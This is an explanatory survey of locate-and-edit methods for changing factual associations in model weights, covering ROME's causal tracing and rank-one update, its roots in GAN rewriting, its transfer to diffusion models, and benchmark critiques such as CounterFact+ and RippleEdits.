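# Locate-and-edit methods for factual knowledge in language models, and their transfer to image generators

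## Background: weight matrices as memories, in text and image models

Locate-and-edit methods change one piece of knowledge in a trained neural network without training it again. A language model that completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" must store that association somewhere in its weights, the numbers set during training. A locate-and-edit method searches for a weight matrix that is important for recalling the association, then uses a formula to change that matrix so that the model answers, say, "Paris". Researchers write such an association as a subject, a relation and an object, as in (Space Needle, is in, Seattle). They usually choose a false new object because, if the model gives that answer only after the edit, the edit must have caused it.

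Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced the best-known locate-and-edit method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They built it mainly to find out how a model stores facts, and said that they did not intend it for large-scale use. Later work tried to make it practical, and other groups adapted the approach to text-to-image models. Both lines of work rely on the old idea that a matrix can serve as a memory.

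### What a transformer layer computes

Current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector of numbers, its hidden state. A stack of layers then updates these vectors, and every layer adds two things to each of them. Attention adds information from other tokens; in GPT-style models a token can draw only on the tokens before it. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward layer) then adds something that it computes for each token separately. In the notation of Meng and colleagues, the hidden state of token i after layer l is

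h_i(l) = h_i(l−1) + a_i(l) + m_i(l)

where a is the attention contribution and m the MLP contribution. The hidden state is thus a running total, and the model reads its prediction of the next token off the final total at the last position.

The MLP consists of two matrices with a nonlinear function between them. The first matrix, W_fc, turns the normalised state into an intermediate vector, and the nonlinear function damps or zeroes that vector's negative entries. The second matrix, W_proj, which ROME edits, turns the result into the vector m.

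### A matrix that stores pairs

A linear associative memory is a matrix W that stores pairs of vectors. Each pair consists of a memory key k and a memory value v, and multiplying W by k gives v, at least approximately. Teuvo Kohonen and James Anderson described this independently in the 1970s.

Storage is easiest when the keys have length one and are all at right angles to each other. The matrix can then be a sum of one product per key-value pair, W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …, and the pairs do not interfere with one another. For example, if k₁ = (1, 0), v₁ = (3, 1), k₂ = (0, 1) and v₂ = (0, 2), then W has rows (3, 0) and (1, 2). Multiplying W by k₁ gives (3, 1), and multiplying it by k₂ gives (0, 2).

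However, a matrix with N columns has room for only N such keys. To store more, Kohonen settled for approximate recall. With the keys as the columns of a matrix K and their values in the same order as the columns of V, he used ordinary least squares to find the W that minimizes the squared error ‖V − WK‖², which gives WK ≈ V.

A matrix can store many more pairs if retrieval doesn't have to be exact. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) derives the capacity when each retrieved vector only has to match its own target better than any other stored target. For a large d-by-d matrix, the maximum number of pairs p satisfies p log p = d²/2. For d = 1,000, this gives about 46,000 pairs, compared with 1,000 in the exact scheme.

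An edit overwrites one key-value pair. The new matrix must return a chosen value v\* for a chosen key k\* while keeping the squared error on all the old pairs as small as possible. The solution is a rank-one update, which adds to W the product of a column vector and a row vector.

The algebra is sound, but the weights of a real network come from training, not from storing pairs, so calling them a "memory" is an interpretation. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) treats each neuron in the MLP as a separate memory cell, with a key in the first matrix that responds to some pattern in the text and a value in the second that favours certain next words. Meng and colleagues instead treated the whole of W_proj as one linear associative memory, and presented this as a hypothesis to test with their edits. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) offers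 some support, citing experiments in which transformers trained on factual-recall tasks came to use their weight matrices in this way. However, a model trained only to recall facts is more likely to do this than GPT.

### The first edits were to pictures

*Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (Bau, Liu and colleagues, 2020) made the same kind of edit in a GAN (generative adversarial network) two years before ROME. A GAN's generator turns a vector of random numbers into an image, without a text prompt. It learns by competing with a second network that tries to tell its images from real ones. The generator's layers are convolutional, so they apply the same weights at every location in a grid of features.

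Bau and colleagues treated the feature vector at one location as the key and the small patch of features that the layer produces around that location as the value. For a layer that turns 512 channels into 256 with a 3×3 kernel, the key has 512 entries and the value has 256 × 3 × 3 = 2,304, so the layer's weights form a 2,304-by-512 matrix. They found that one key tends to match similar places in many images, which is why changing a single key-value pair can change a whole class of images.

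To put hats on horses, for example, a user copies a rider's helmet from one generated image and pastes it onto a horse's head in another. This sets the value. The user then selects a few more horse heads, and the program computes the key from them. After about eight seconds of computation on one graphics card, the generator draws hats on horses of many shapes and poses, although its training data contained no horse with a hat.

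The edit differed slightly from the least-squares solution, which does not hold exactly in a real convolutional layer because further nonlinear steps follow the matrix. Bau and colleagues kept the row vector from the linear theory and searched for the rest of the update by gradient descent. ROME could drop the search at this step because nothing nonlinear follows W_proj inside the MLP. It computes the update directly from the least-squares problem, which is called a closed-form edit.

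They compared three edits with fine-tuning (further training of all the weights on the desired result), using 10,000 generated images for each edit. They counted smiles with an image classifier and dome pixels with a segmentation model. To measure unwanted change, they used LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look (0 for identical images), on the parts of the picture that should have stayed the same.

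| Edit | What counts as success | Memory edit | Fine-tuning | Unwanted change: memory edit | Unwanted change: fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Church domes to spires | Dome pixels changed | 92.0% | 41.2% | 0.02 | 0.36 |
| Church domes to trees | Dome pixels changed | 48.7% | 10.2% | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| Faces to smiling faces | Smiling faces (78.4% before) | 84.4% | 85.8% | 0.04 | 0.40 |

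The most impressive results are in the columns on unwanted change. The results on success are mixed. The smile edit changed the share of smiling faces by only six points, and fewer than half of the dome pixels turned into trees. In pairwise comparisons, human raters preferred the memory edit to fine-tuning by a wide margin, but in the spire test they found the unedited church more realistic 63.8% of the time.

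Two further experiments are closer to changing a "fact". The church generator had learned to draw stock-photo watermarks. Out of 1,000 images, 64 had a watermark in the middle and 26 had one at the bottom. A rank-one update removed all of them, while switching off the 30 neurons most correlated with the watermarks left six. In a kitchen generator, Bau and colleagues reversed the rule that bright windows go with bright reflections on the table, so that adding a window dimmed the reflection. They showed example images of this result but gave no count.

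To choose which layer to edit for the kitchen, they tried every layer and kept the one where a rank-one change fitted best. More generally, they took a layer to be suitable if a patch of its features looked the same when the network rendered it alone as when it rendered the whole picture. This procedure is rougher than the one introduced with ROME.

When Bau and colleagues removed glasses from faces, the edits also left behind the distortion from the lenses and some of the side pieces. An edit had changed the object but missed one of its consequences, a failure that researchers later found in language models too.

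The lamp example has the same flaw. Marks (2023), in *Turning off lights with model editing*, retells a story that David Bau, a co-author of both the GAN paper and ROME, tells in talks. Bau's group wanted a picture of a bedroom with its lamps switched off and could not get one from text-to-image generators by rewording the prompt. Marks tried three prompts on DALL-E 2, OpenAI's 2022 generator, and got one borderline success, in which the whole room was dark. In a GAN trained on bedrooms, the group found a single neuron that controlled the brightness of the lamps. They could turn the lamps off by setting its value, but the light the lamps had cast on the wall remained. According to Marks, the group also found about 20 other neurons that governed subtler lighting effects, but no neuron that would dim just one of two lamps.

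This method is related to the edits above, but it sets an internal value while the network runs and leaves the weights unchanged. Cui, Jahanian and colleagues (2022) published the work behind the story in *Local Relighting of Real Scenes*. They marked the lamp pixels in one image and picked the channel that most influenced those pixels. Positive settings brightened the lamps realistically, while negative ones often painted an unnatural dark patch over them. They were able to change one lamp alone by applying the new setting only inside a mask drawn around it. The limit that Marks reports therefore applies when a single neuron is changed across the whole image, and restricting the change to the right area avoids it.

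*Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021) applied the rank-one update to image classifiers, and ROME applied it to language models in 2022.

### How a text-to-image model reads its prompt

Image generators have since moved from GANs to diffusion models, which do take a prompt. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each of many steps until an image remains. In Stable Diffusion, a widely used example, a text encoder with 123 million parameters turns the prompt into one vector per token. A denoiser with about 860 million parameters then removes the noise at each step, using a convolutional network called a U-Net. These parameter counts come from *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026).

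The two parts connect in the cross-attention layers, a design from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). Each location in the half-finished image produces a query vector. Two matrices, W_k and W_v, turn each text vector c into an attention key W_k c and an attention value W_v c. The better a location's query matches a token's key, the more of that token's value the location receives. This is how the word "roses" affects the part of the picture where the roses are.

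Attention has its own "keys" and "values", which are different from the keys and values of a memory. Seen as memories, W_k and W_v both take a text vector as the memory key. The memory value is an attention key for W_k and an attention value for W_v. Both outputs depend only on the prompt, so they are the same at every denoising step and for every image generated from it. *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) introduced TIME, an editing method that targets these two matrices for that reason.

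Newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux replace the U-Net with a transformer that processes text and image tokens together, with separate weights for each type, as *Ultra-High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2025) describes. Findings about where to edit the older models therefore may not hold for the newer ones.

### Three measures of an edit

Researchers judge an edit by three measures. Take the edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris.

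- **Efficacy** is how often the edited model gives the new answer to the very prompt used for the edit.
- **Generalisation** is how often the new answer also appears for rewordings and in new contexts. Papers also call it the paraphrase score or generality.
- **Specificity**, or locality, is how far the facts that should not change stay unchanged. The hard cases are the neighbours: other Seattle landmarks should remain in Seattle.

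Any one of these is easy to satisfy at the expense of another. A model that answered "Paris" to every question about location would have perfect efficacy and generalisation, and an edit that did nothing would have perfect specificity.

Percentages from different papers are not always comparable, even when the metrics have the same name. Meng and colleagues counted an edit as effective on their own test set if the new object became more probable than the old one. On an older question-answering set, they used a stricter test that required the new object to be the model's top answer. Results for image models also depend on a person or another model judging whether the picture shows the new fact.

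### Three things "transfer" can mean

The claim that locate-and-edit methods transfer to image generators can mean at least three things, each of which needs its own evidence.

Transfer can mean that the same formula applies to both kinds of model. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) presents a closed-form edit for cross-attention and shows that TIME and MEMIT, ROME's successor for editing many facts at once, are special cases of it. The paper describes the edit as applicable to any linear projection layer, which is unsurprising because least squares works on any matrix. It takes an experiment to find out whether a model with the edited matrix produces the right images and leaves other images unchanged.

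Transfer can mean that the location procedure also works on image generators. ROME's procedure is causal tracing, which damages the model's input and then restores single internal states to see which of them bring back the right answer. In GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this pointed to MLPs in the middle layers. One can run the same procedure on an image generator, and it might find one clear site, several sites, or a site where edits work badly. ROME's editing formula could work in an image model even if tracing didn't show where to apply it.

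Transfer can also mean that a single edit carries over from a model's text answers to the images it generates. This question applies only to unified multimodal models, which both answer in text and generate images. *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that is edited to say apples are blue, then asked for a picture of an apple with no colour mentioned. Across the paper's tests, efficacy in text reached about 92%, while the best accuracy for images generated directly from the prompt was 18.5%.

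## ROME: changing one fact in one layer

Meng and colleagues used ROME to test the result of causal tracing. If tracing identifies the right place, changing a single matrix there should be enough to change the fact.

### Three runs of the same prompt

Causal tracing compares three runs of a model on the same prompt. Meng and colleagues applied it to GPT-2 XL with 1,000 prompts that the model completes correctly, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown".

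In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally while the researchers record the hidden state of every token after each of the 48 layers. On average, the model gives the correct next token ("Seattle" in this example) a probability of 27.0%.

In the corrupted run, Meng and colleagues hide the subject by adding random noise to the input vectors of its tokens, leaving the other words intact. The noise has a standard deviation three times that of the model's token vectors. A city would still complete the sentence, but the input no longer identifies the building, and the average probability of the correct token falls to about 8.5%. They call this drop of 18.6 percentage points the total effect.

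The restoration run starts from the same noisy input. At one chosen token and layer, the researchers overwrite the hidden state with the value they recorded in the clean run, and the model computes everything after that as usual. The indirect effect of the state is the probability that it brings back:

indirect effect = P(correct answer, one state restored) − P(correct answer, corrupted)

Repeating this for every token and every layer gives a map of the states that matter.

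High values appear in two regions of the map: at the last token of the prompt in the final layers, and at the last token of the subject in the middle layers. The first is expected, since the model's prediction is read from there. In the second, the best state, at layer 15, restores 8.7 points on average, nearly half of the total effect. Because a token in GPT-2 can draw only on earlier tokens, this state can't contain anything about the words "is in downtown". The model therefore seems to retrieve information about the Space Needle before it has processed the words that specify which fact is needed.

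Meng and colleagues also restored the attention and MLP outputs separately. Restoring a single module's output did almost nothing, so they restored the outputs of ten neighbouring layers at once. At the last subject token, the MLP outputs then recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention outputs only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt.

To check the role of the MLPs in another way, they restored a hidden state at the last subject token as before, but froze the later MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing the attention outputs made no such difference. The likely explanation is that an early state helps by feeding the middle MLPs, and that a later state already contains what those MLPs added.

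Some prompts differed from the average. For a prompt about the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the important token was "Mitsubishi", and for one about the maker of Windows Media Player it was "Windows", although neither is the last token of the subject. The maps for two larger models, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion), looked similar to the one for GPT-2 XL, but attention in the first layers mattered more.

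Meng and colleagues hypothesised from the traces that each MLP in the middle layers takes in a vector representing the subject and outputs properties of that subject that the model memorised in training. In their account, these outputs add up over several layers, and attention in the high layers copies the sum to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any middle MLP could store any fact equally well.

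### How much the map depends on the method

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated the tracing on GPT-2 XL, but corrupted the prompt by swapping the subject for a similar one instead of adding noise. For example, "The Eiffel Tower is in" became "The Colosseum is in". On 145 such pairs, the clear MLP peak around layer 16 almost disappeared. The peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped subjects, depending on how many layers they restored together.

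They suspect that noise removes information and may also disrupt the model's internal mechanisms, because such inputs were absent from its training. Their evidence is tentative and comes from a different task, in which a smaller GPT-2 model names the person who receives something. They do not claim that the results with noise are illusory.

Zhang and Nanda also compared the effect of restoring several neighbouring MLPs at once to the sum of the effects of restoring each one alone. When they used noise as the corruption, the joint peak was 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum, and the single-layer results had only a weak peak. The ten-layer blocks in the original traces therefore make the effect look more concentrated than it is.

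The role of the MLPs may also depend on the model family. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, traced 17 models. In GPT and LLaMA models, restoring early MLP layers had a large effect, as Meng and colleagues would have predicted. In Qwen models and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, restoring early attention layers had the larger effect.

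In Qwen, freezing those attention outputs at their corrupted values barely reduced the effect, which seemed to contradict the restoration experiment. When Choe and colleagues instead set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero, the results again pointed to attention. The hypothesis about MLPs is therefore better supported for GPT-style models than for transformers in general.

### Choosing the key and the value

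To test the hypothesis, Meng and colleagues picked one MLP, at layer 18, and tried to insert arbitrary facts by changing its second matrix, W_proj. For each fact they needed a memory key for the subject and a memory value for the new property.

The key is the vector that enters W_proj at the last token of the subject. It varies with whatever text comes before the subject, so they averaged it over N random prefixes x_j that GPT-2 XL itself had generated:

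k = (1/N) Σ_j k(x_j + subject)

The paper's main text describes 50 prefixes of two to ten tokens, while the implementation appendix describes 20, half of them five tokens long and half ten. Without the prefixes, ROME's overall score on the paper's main test fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found that the released code departed from the paper by using the averaged key in some parts of the editing formula and the key from the bare prompt in others. They blame this mismatch for certain edits that break the model. They ran 5,000 single edits on GPT-2 XL with each kind of key used consistently. The paraphrase score was 95.8% with the averaged key and 88.7% with the bare key, while efficacy and specificity differed little, so averaging mainly helps generalisation. The original code scored 96.4% in the same comparison, so the mismatch doesn't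 explain ROME's good results on single edits.

Finding the value takes more work, because no formula gives the vector that stands for "is in Paris". Meng and colleagues searched for it by gradient descent. They replaced the MLP's output at the last subject token with a trial vector z, ran the rest of the model, and adjusted z to reduce a loss with two terms:

L(z) = average over prefixes of −log P(new object | prefix + prompt) + KL(predictions with z ‖ original predictions)

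The first term falls as "Paris" becomes more probable. The second compares the model's predictions with and without the trial vector for a prompt of the form "The Space Needle is a". KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they are identical.

The penalty helps preserve other facts about the subject. If the hypothesis is right, the MLP output that the trial vector replaces at the last subject token carries several properties of the Space Needle at once, since the model hasn't yet processed the words that determine which one is needed. A search that rewarded only "Paris" could lose the fact that the Space Needle is a tower. Meng and colleagues call this kind of loss essence drift.

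The penalty reduces drift but doesn't always prevent it. After an edit to make Microsoft the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, GPT-2 XL wrote that Microsoft had used it for years as a standard for Microsoft Office.

The search for z takes at most 20 steps and does not change the model's weights. Only the next step, which writes the key and value into W_proj, is closed-form.

### Deriving the weight change

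Let W be the original W_proj, and let K and V again hold a sample of memory keys and their values. If W is the least-squares solution for these pairs, the derivative of the squared error is zero there, so

W K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ

The edited matrix W' should keep the same error as small as possible while satisfying W'k = v exactly. The standard tool for a problem with such a condition is a Lagrange multiplier, here a vector λ. One looks for the point where the derivative of

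½‖W'K − V‖² − λᵀ(W'k − v)

with respect to W' is zero, which gives

W' K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ + λkᵀ

Subtracting the equation for W from the equation for W' removes V. With C = KKᵀ, the result is

(W' − W) C = λkᵀ

and, since C is symmetric and has an inverse,

W' = W + λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

The condition W'k = v then determines λ. Substituting W' into it gives v = Wk + λ(kᵀC⁻¹k). If r = v − Wk is the gap between the value the matrix should return and the one it returns now, then λ = r / (kᵀC⁻¹k), and the edit is

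**W' = W + r (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)**

The added term is the rank-one update that gives ROME its name. Since V no longer appears in the formula, the update can be computed without knowing which values the network stores.

C is the covariance of the sampled keys, computed without subtracting their mean. Meng and colleagues estimated it by running Wikipedia articles through the model and sampling 100,000 keys from all tokens, not just those in a subject. They computed it once and reused it for every edit. Its overall scale doesn't affect the edit, because C⁻¹ appears in both the numerator and the denominator.

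The derivation assumes that training left W at the least-squares solution for some set of stored pairs. This is part of the hypothesis and hasn't been established, but the formula doesn't need it. If V is defined as WK, the matrix's current outputs for the sampled keys, the starting equation holds automatically, and the formula gives the edit that changes those outputs least. This is true for any matrix, even one that isn't a memory in any meaningful sense, so support for the hypothesis has to come from how the edited model behaves.

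The formula also makes clear what happens to any other key q:

W'q = Wq + r · (kᵀC⁻¹q) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The edit shifts every output it changes by some fraction of the same vector r, depending on the key. The fraction is 1 for the edited key. It should be close to 1 when the same subject appears in another context, so that the edit generalises, and close to 0 when the subject is a different Seattle landmark, so that the edit is specific.

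### A two-dimensional example

Let W be the 2×2 identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The sampled keys are (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the edited matrix should map (1, 0) to (0, 1).

Summing kkᵀ over the two sampled keys gives C, with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). Its inverse has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). For k = (1, 0), C⁻¹k = (1, −1) and kᵀC⁻¹k = 1. The gap is r = (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). The product r(C⁻¹k)ᵀ has rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Adding it to the identity gives W', which has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) and swaps the two coordinates.

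Without C⁻¹, the update simplifies to r kᵀ / (kᵀk), and the edited matrix has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

| Input | Before the edit | After, with C⁻¹ | After, without C⁻¹ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0), the edited key | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1), in the sample | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 2) |
| (0, 1), not in the sample | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

Both updates insert the new pair. With C⁻¹, the edit leaves the value for the other sampled key, (1, 1), unchanged, but it changes the value for (0, 1), which wasn't in the sample. Without C⁻¹, it changes the value for (1, 1) but not for (0, 1), which is at right angles to the edited key. The formula therefore protects the keys that the sample represents, but it can seriously distort the values for other keys.

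In GPT-2 XL, the 100,000 sampled keys far outnumber the dimensions of a key, so an edit can't preserve the layer's output for every key exactly. It can only keep the total squared change in these outputs small, and the outputs for a few keys may still change a lot.

### Editing at different layers and tokens

Meng and colleagues repeated the edit at many combinations of layer and token in GPT-2 XL. It worked best at the last token of the subject, where generalisation and specificity both peaked in the middle layers and generalisation was best at layer 18. These results match the average trace quite well, though later researchers questioned whether tracing helps to choose the layer for an individual fact.

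They also tried fine-tuning the attention weights at layer 33, near the centre of the strong attention effect at the end of the prompt. When they used each method to move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, both edited models completed the original prompt with "Rome". But when asked what the Eiffel Tower is, the model with edited attention called it a symbol of France, while the ROME-edited model called it the symbol of Rome. The attention edit had tied "Rome" to one phrasing, as expected if late attention only reads out information that earlier layers have retrieved.

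### The zsRE and CounterFact tests

Meng and colleagues compared ROME with other editors on two datasets. The first, Zero-Shot Relation Extraction (zsRE), is a set of questions that earlier editing papers had used. Each of its 10,000 records contains a question with the answer to insert, a rewording of that question, and an unrelated question. In one record, the main question is what year the Panzer 58 was commissioned (1958), and the unrelated question is when the Wave Hill walk-off ended. An edit succeeds if the correct answer becomes the model's top prediction.

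This test has two weaknesses. The inserted facts are true, so the model may already have partly learned them, and GPT-2 XL answered 22.2% of the questions correctly before any edit. The unrelated questions are also so far from the edited fact that they barely detect damage. The unedited model answered 24.2% of them correctly, and after editing the score was between 23.2% and 24.9% for every method.

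The ROME researchers built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements to which the model initially gives a low probability. In one record, Gazi University's headquarters are in Glasgow instead of Ankara. The record also includes two rewordings and ten neighbourhood prompts about other organisations that really are based in Ankara, such as the Turkish Historical Society. A program found these neighbours by searching Wikidata for subjects with the same relation and the same true object.

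Here the new object only has to be more probable than the true one, even if it isn't the top answer. On neighbourhood prompts, the true object must stay more probable than the new one. The overall score is the harmonic mean of efficacy, generalisation and specificity, which is low if any one of them is low.

The comparison included two versions of fine-tuning, each changing a single layer. The constrained version limits how far any weight may move. The comparison also included two hypernetwork editors, KE and MEND. A hypernetwork is a separate network trained in advance to predict a suitable weight change for each new fact. Meng and colleagues tested both editors as released, along with versions they trained on data of the same kind as each test. The table gives the results for GPT-2 XL in per cent.

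| Editor | zsRE: efficacy | zsRE: generalisation | CounterFact: efficacy | CounterFact: generalisation | CounterFact: specificity | CounterFact: score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 22.2 | 21.3 | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.6 | 82.1 | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 92.3 | 47.2 | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| KE, as released | 65.5 | 61.4 | 84.3 | 75.4 | 30.9 | 52.2 |
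| KE, trained for the test | 92.4 | 90.0 | 99.9 | 95.8 | 6.9 | 18.1 |
| MEND, as released | 75.9 | 65.3 | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
| MEND, trained for the test | 99.4 | 99.3 | 100.0 | 97.0 | 5.5 | 14.9 |
| ROME | 99.8 | 88.1 | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

ROME is competitive on zsRE, but the specially trained version of MEND generalises better and plain fine-tuning isn't far behind. CounterFact separates the methods because its neighbours are close to the edited subject. The trained hypernetworks generalise about as well as ROME there, but they do so by giving the new object in answer to almost any prompt. After a typical MEND edit, nearly all the Ankara institutions would move to Glasgow too. Constrained fine-tuning has the opposite problem and misses about half of the rewordings. ROME loses less than three points of specificity compared with the unedited model, although stricter tests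 later gave less favourable results.

The results on GPT-J were similar. ROME scored 91.5, and the next best method, constrained fine-tuning, scored 68.7.

An edit that succeeds on CounterFact can still favor the new fact less strongly in some wordings than in others. On the prompt used for the edit, ROME made the new object more probable than the old one by an average of 97.9 percentage points. On rewordings, the average margin was 62.7 points.

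Meng and colleagues also examined longer generated text. After an edit changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL described him as working with a fellow physician and as the inventor of the first vaccine. Both before and after the edit, it placed Robert Millikan, another physicist, in astronomy and astrophysics.

Fifteen volunteers compared passages about 50 inserted facts. They were 1.8 times more likely to rate the ROME text as more consistent with the new fact than the text from constrained fine-tuning. However, they found the ROME text somewhat less fluent, a loss the automatic fluency measure had not detected.

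### Stronger baselines and stricter scoring

Fine-tuning does better when researchers design it for the task. In *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*, Gangadhar and Stratos (2024) trained GPT-2 XL to predict only the new answer, not the prompt. They also trained it on prompts with random words in front and on 15 similar facts that should stay the same. This method beat ROME on zsRE, with an overall score of 51.4 to 47.9. On CounterFact it scored 83.1, compared with 65.1 for the original fine-tuning baseline and 89.2 for ROME. Much of ROME's original lead over fine-tuning therefore came from a weak baseline.

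*Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) makes a related criticism of how researchers fine-tune models on a series of facts. Researchers usually train on one fact until the model has learned it, then move on to the next, so later edits interfere with earlier ones. Going through the whole set repeatedly in small batches, as in ordinary training, worked much better.

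ROME's near-perfect efficacy also depends partly on the scoring. In many later editing papers, the test for an answer of several tokens gives the model the correct earlier tokens before it predicts the next one and cuts the output off at the length of the correct answer, neither of which happens in ordinary use. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, let edited models write until they stopped by themselves and had another language model judge the answers. They made one edit at a time with a corrected version of ROME.

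| Model | zsRE: usual scoring | zsRE: free answers | CounterFact: usual scoring | CounterFact: free answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 96.4% | 74.1% | 99.6% | 83.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 75.7% | 60.8% | 96.5% | 86.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 99.6% | 82.0% | 99.9% | 87.7% |

These figures are for efficacy. On reworded CounterFact prompts, the edited models gave the right answer only 42% to 49% of the time when generating text freely. The original 96.4% for generalisation used a much easier criterion, since the new object only had to be more probable than the old one. The models also differ, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but the 96.4% clearly shouldn't be read as the share of questions an edited model would answer correctly.

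ROME held up better than some newer methods. In the same experiments, WISE, which adds a separate memory module to the model, fell from 99.9% to 13.9% on zsRE with Llama-2, largely because the model gave the right answer and then went on to write something wrong.

### Limits that Meng and colleagues stated

ROME edits one fact at a time, and Meng and colleagues addressed larger numbers of edits in MEMIT. They studied only factual associations and left open whether logical, spatial or numerical knowledge works the same way. They warned that even after a successful edit, a model will still generate plausible details that are probably false.

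An edit also works in only one direction. Changing what follows "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in" doesn't change what follows "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", so changing both takes two edits. This is because ROME builds the key from the tokens of "Space Needle", and the weight change has its full effect only when a similar vector enters the edited matrix. A prompt that names Seattle but not the Space Needle produces a different key, so the model will probably complete it much as it did before.

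## Tests of what else a single edit changes

CounterFact checks for side effects with prompts about other subjects that don't mention the edited subject. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) tested prompts that do mention it. They used ROME to edit GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters) so that it placed the Louvre in Rome. If "Louvre" came earlier in the prompt, the edited model also completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". They call such unwanted associations "loud facts".

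ROME's formula suggests an explanation. Wherever "Louvre" appears, the edited matrix adds information that makes "Rome" more probable. Attention in later layers can copy this information to later positions in the text, even when the question has nothing to do with the Louvre.

### CounterFact+

Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues built CounterFact+ to measure this problem. It puts a statement of the edited fact before each neighbourhood prompt. Suppose an edit changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. The neighbourhood prompt "The native language of Montesquieu is" then becomes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". The edited model should still complete both prompts with "French".

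The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the true object remained more probable than the new one. MEMIT, which changes several layers instead of one, made one edit at a time here. The fine-tuning results are for the constrained version.

| Model | Editor | CounterFact | CounterFact+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL | None | 78 | 52 |
| GPT-2 XL | Fine-tuning | 71 | 38 |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 76 | 14 |
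| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 77 | 32 |
| GPT-J | None | 83 | 63 |
| GPT-J | Fine-tuning | 79 | 54 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 79 | 33 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 82 | 40 |

The unedited models also do worse on these prompts, possibly because they favour a word they have just read, so editing explains only part of the drop. A fair comparison therefore uses the unedited model on the same prompts as the baseline. Against that baseline, ROME lowers the score by 38 points in GPT-2 XL and 30 in GPT-J, while fine-tuning lowers it by 14 and 9. Fine-tuning is the most specific editor by this measure, but it also generalises poorly, so some of its specificity may reflect a weaker edit.

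These scores compare only two words, the true object and the new one. After the Louvre edit, related words such as "Vatican" also became more likely, which the scores can't detect. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues therefore added a measure that covers every possible next token w:

divergence = Σ_w P(w) log( P(w) / P\*(w) )

Here P is the unedited model's probability and P\* is the edited model's. ROME uses the same Kullback–Leibler divergence as a penalty. In GPT-J, adding the sentence about the edited fact multiplied the divergence by about five for ROME and eleven for MEMIT, but only by 1.6 for fine-tuning.

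### Edits attach to the subject's name

An edit can also have too little effect when the prompt doesn't name the subject. After the edit to Darrieux's mother tongue, GPT-2 answers "English" when the prompt names her, but still answers "French" when it identifies her only through a film she appeared in.

An edit's effect on related words is less predictable. After an edit to what cheese is made from, GPT-2 still gives the old answer for "fromage", the French word for cheese, but the same kind of edit sometimes changes the answer for "cheddar" or "feta". These results come from a few informal trials and vary with the wording. They fit how ROME works, since the names of some cheeses may produce a key similar to that of "cheese" while a synonym does not.

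### What follows from the new fact

If a fact changes, other facts should change with it. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced the RippleEdits benchmark to test this. One example gives the musician Prince an invented sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The table shows GPT-2 XL's accuracy, in per cent, on four of the six tests. MEND is the hypernetwork editor from the ROME comparison.

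| Test | What should hold after the edit | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logical consequences | Carminowe's sibling is Prince | 39.1 | 26.5 | 29.0 |
| Facts about the new object | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's | 17.0 | 37.9 | 35.3 |
| Indirect descriptions of the subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe | 13.6 | 37.7 | 39.1 |
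| Other facts about the subject | Prince's mother stays the same | 34.4 | 37.6 | 39.1 |

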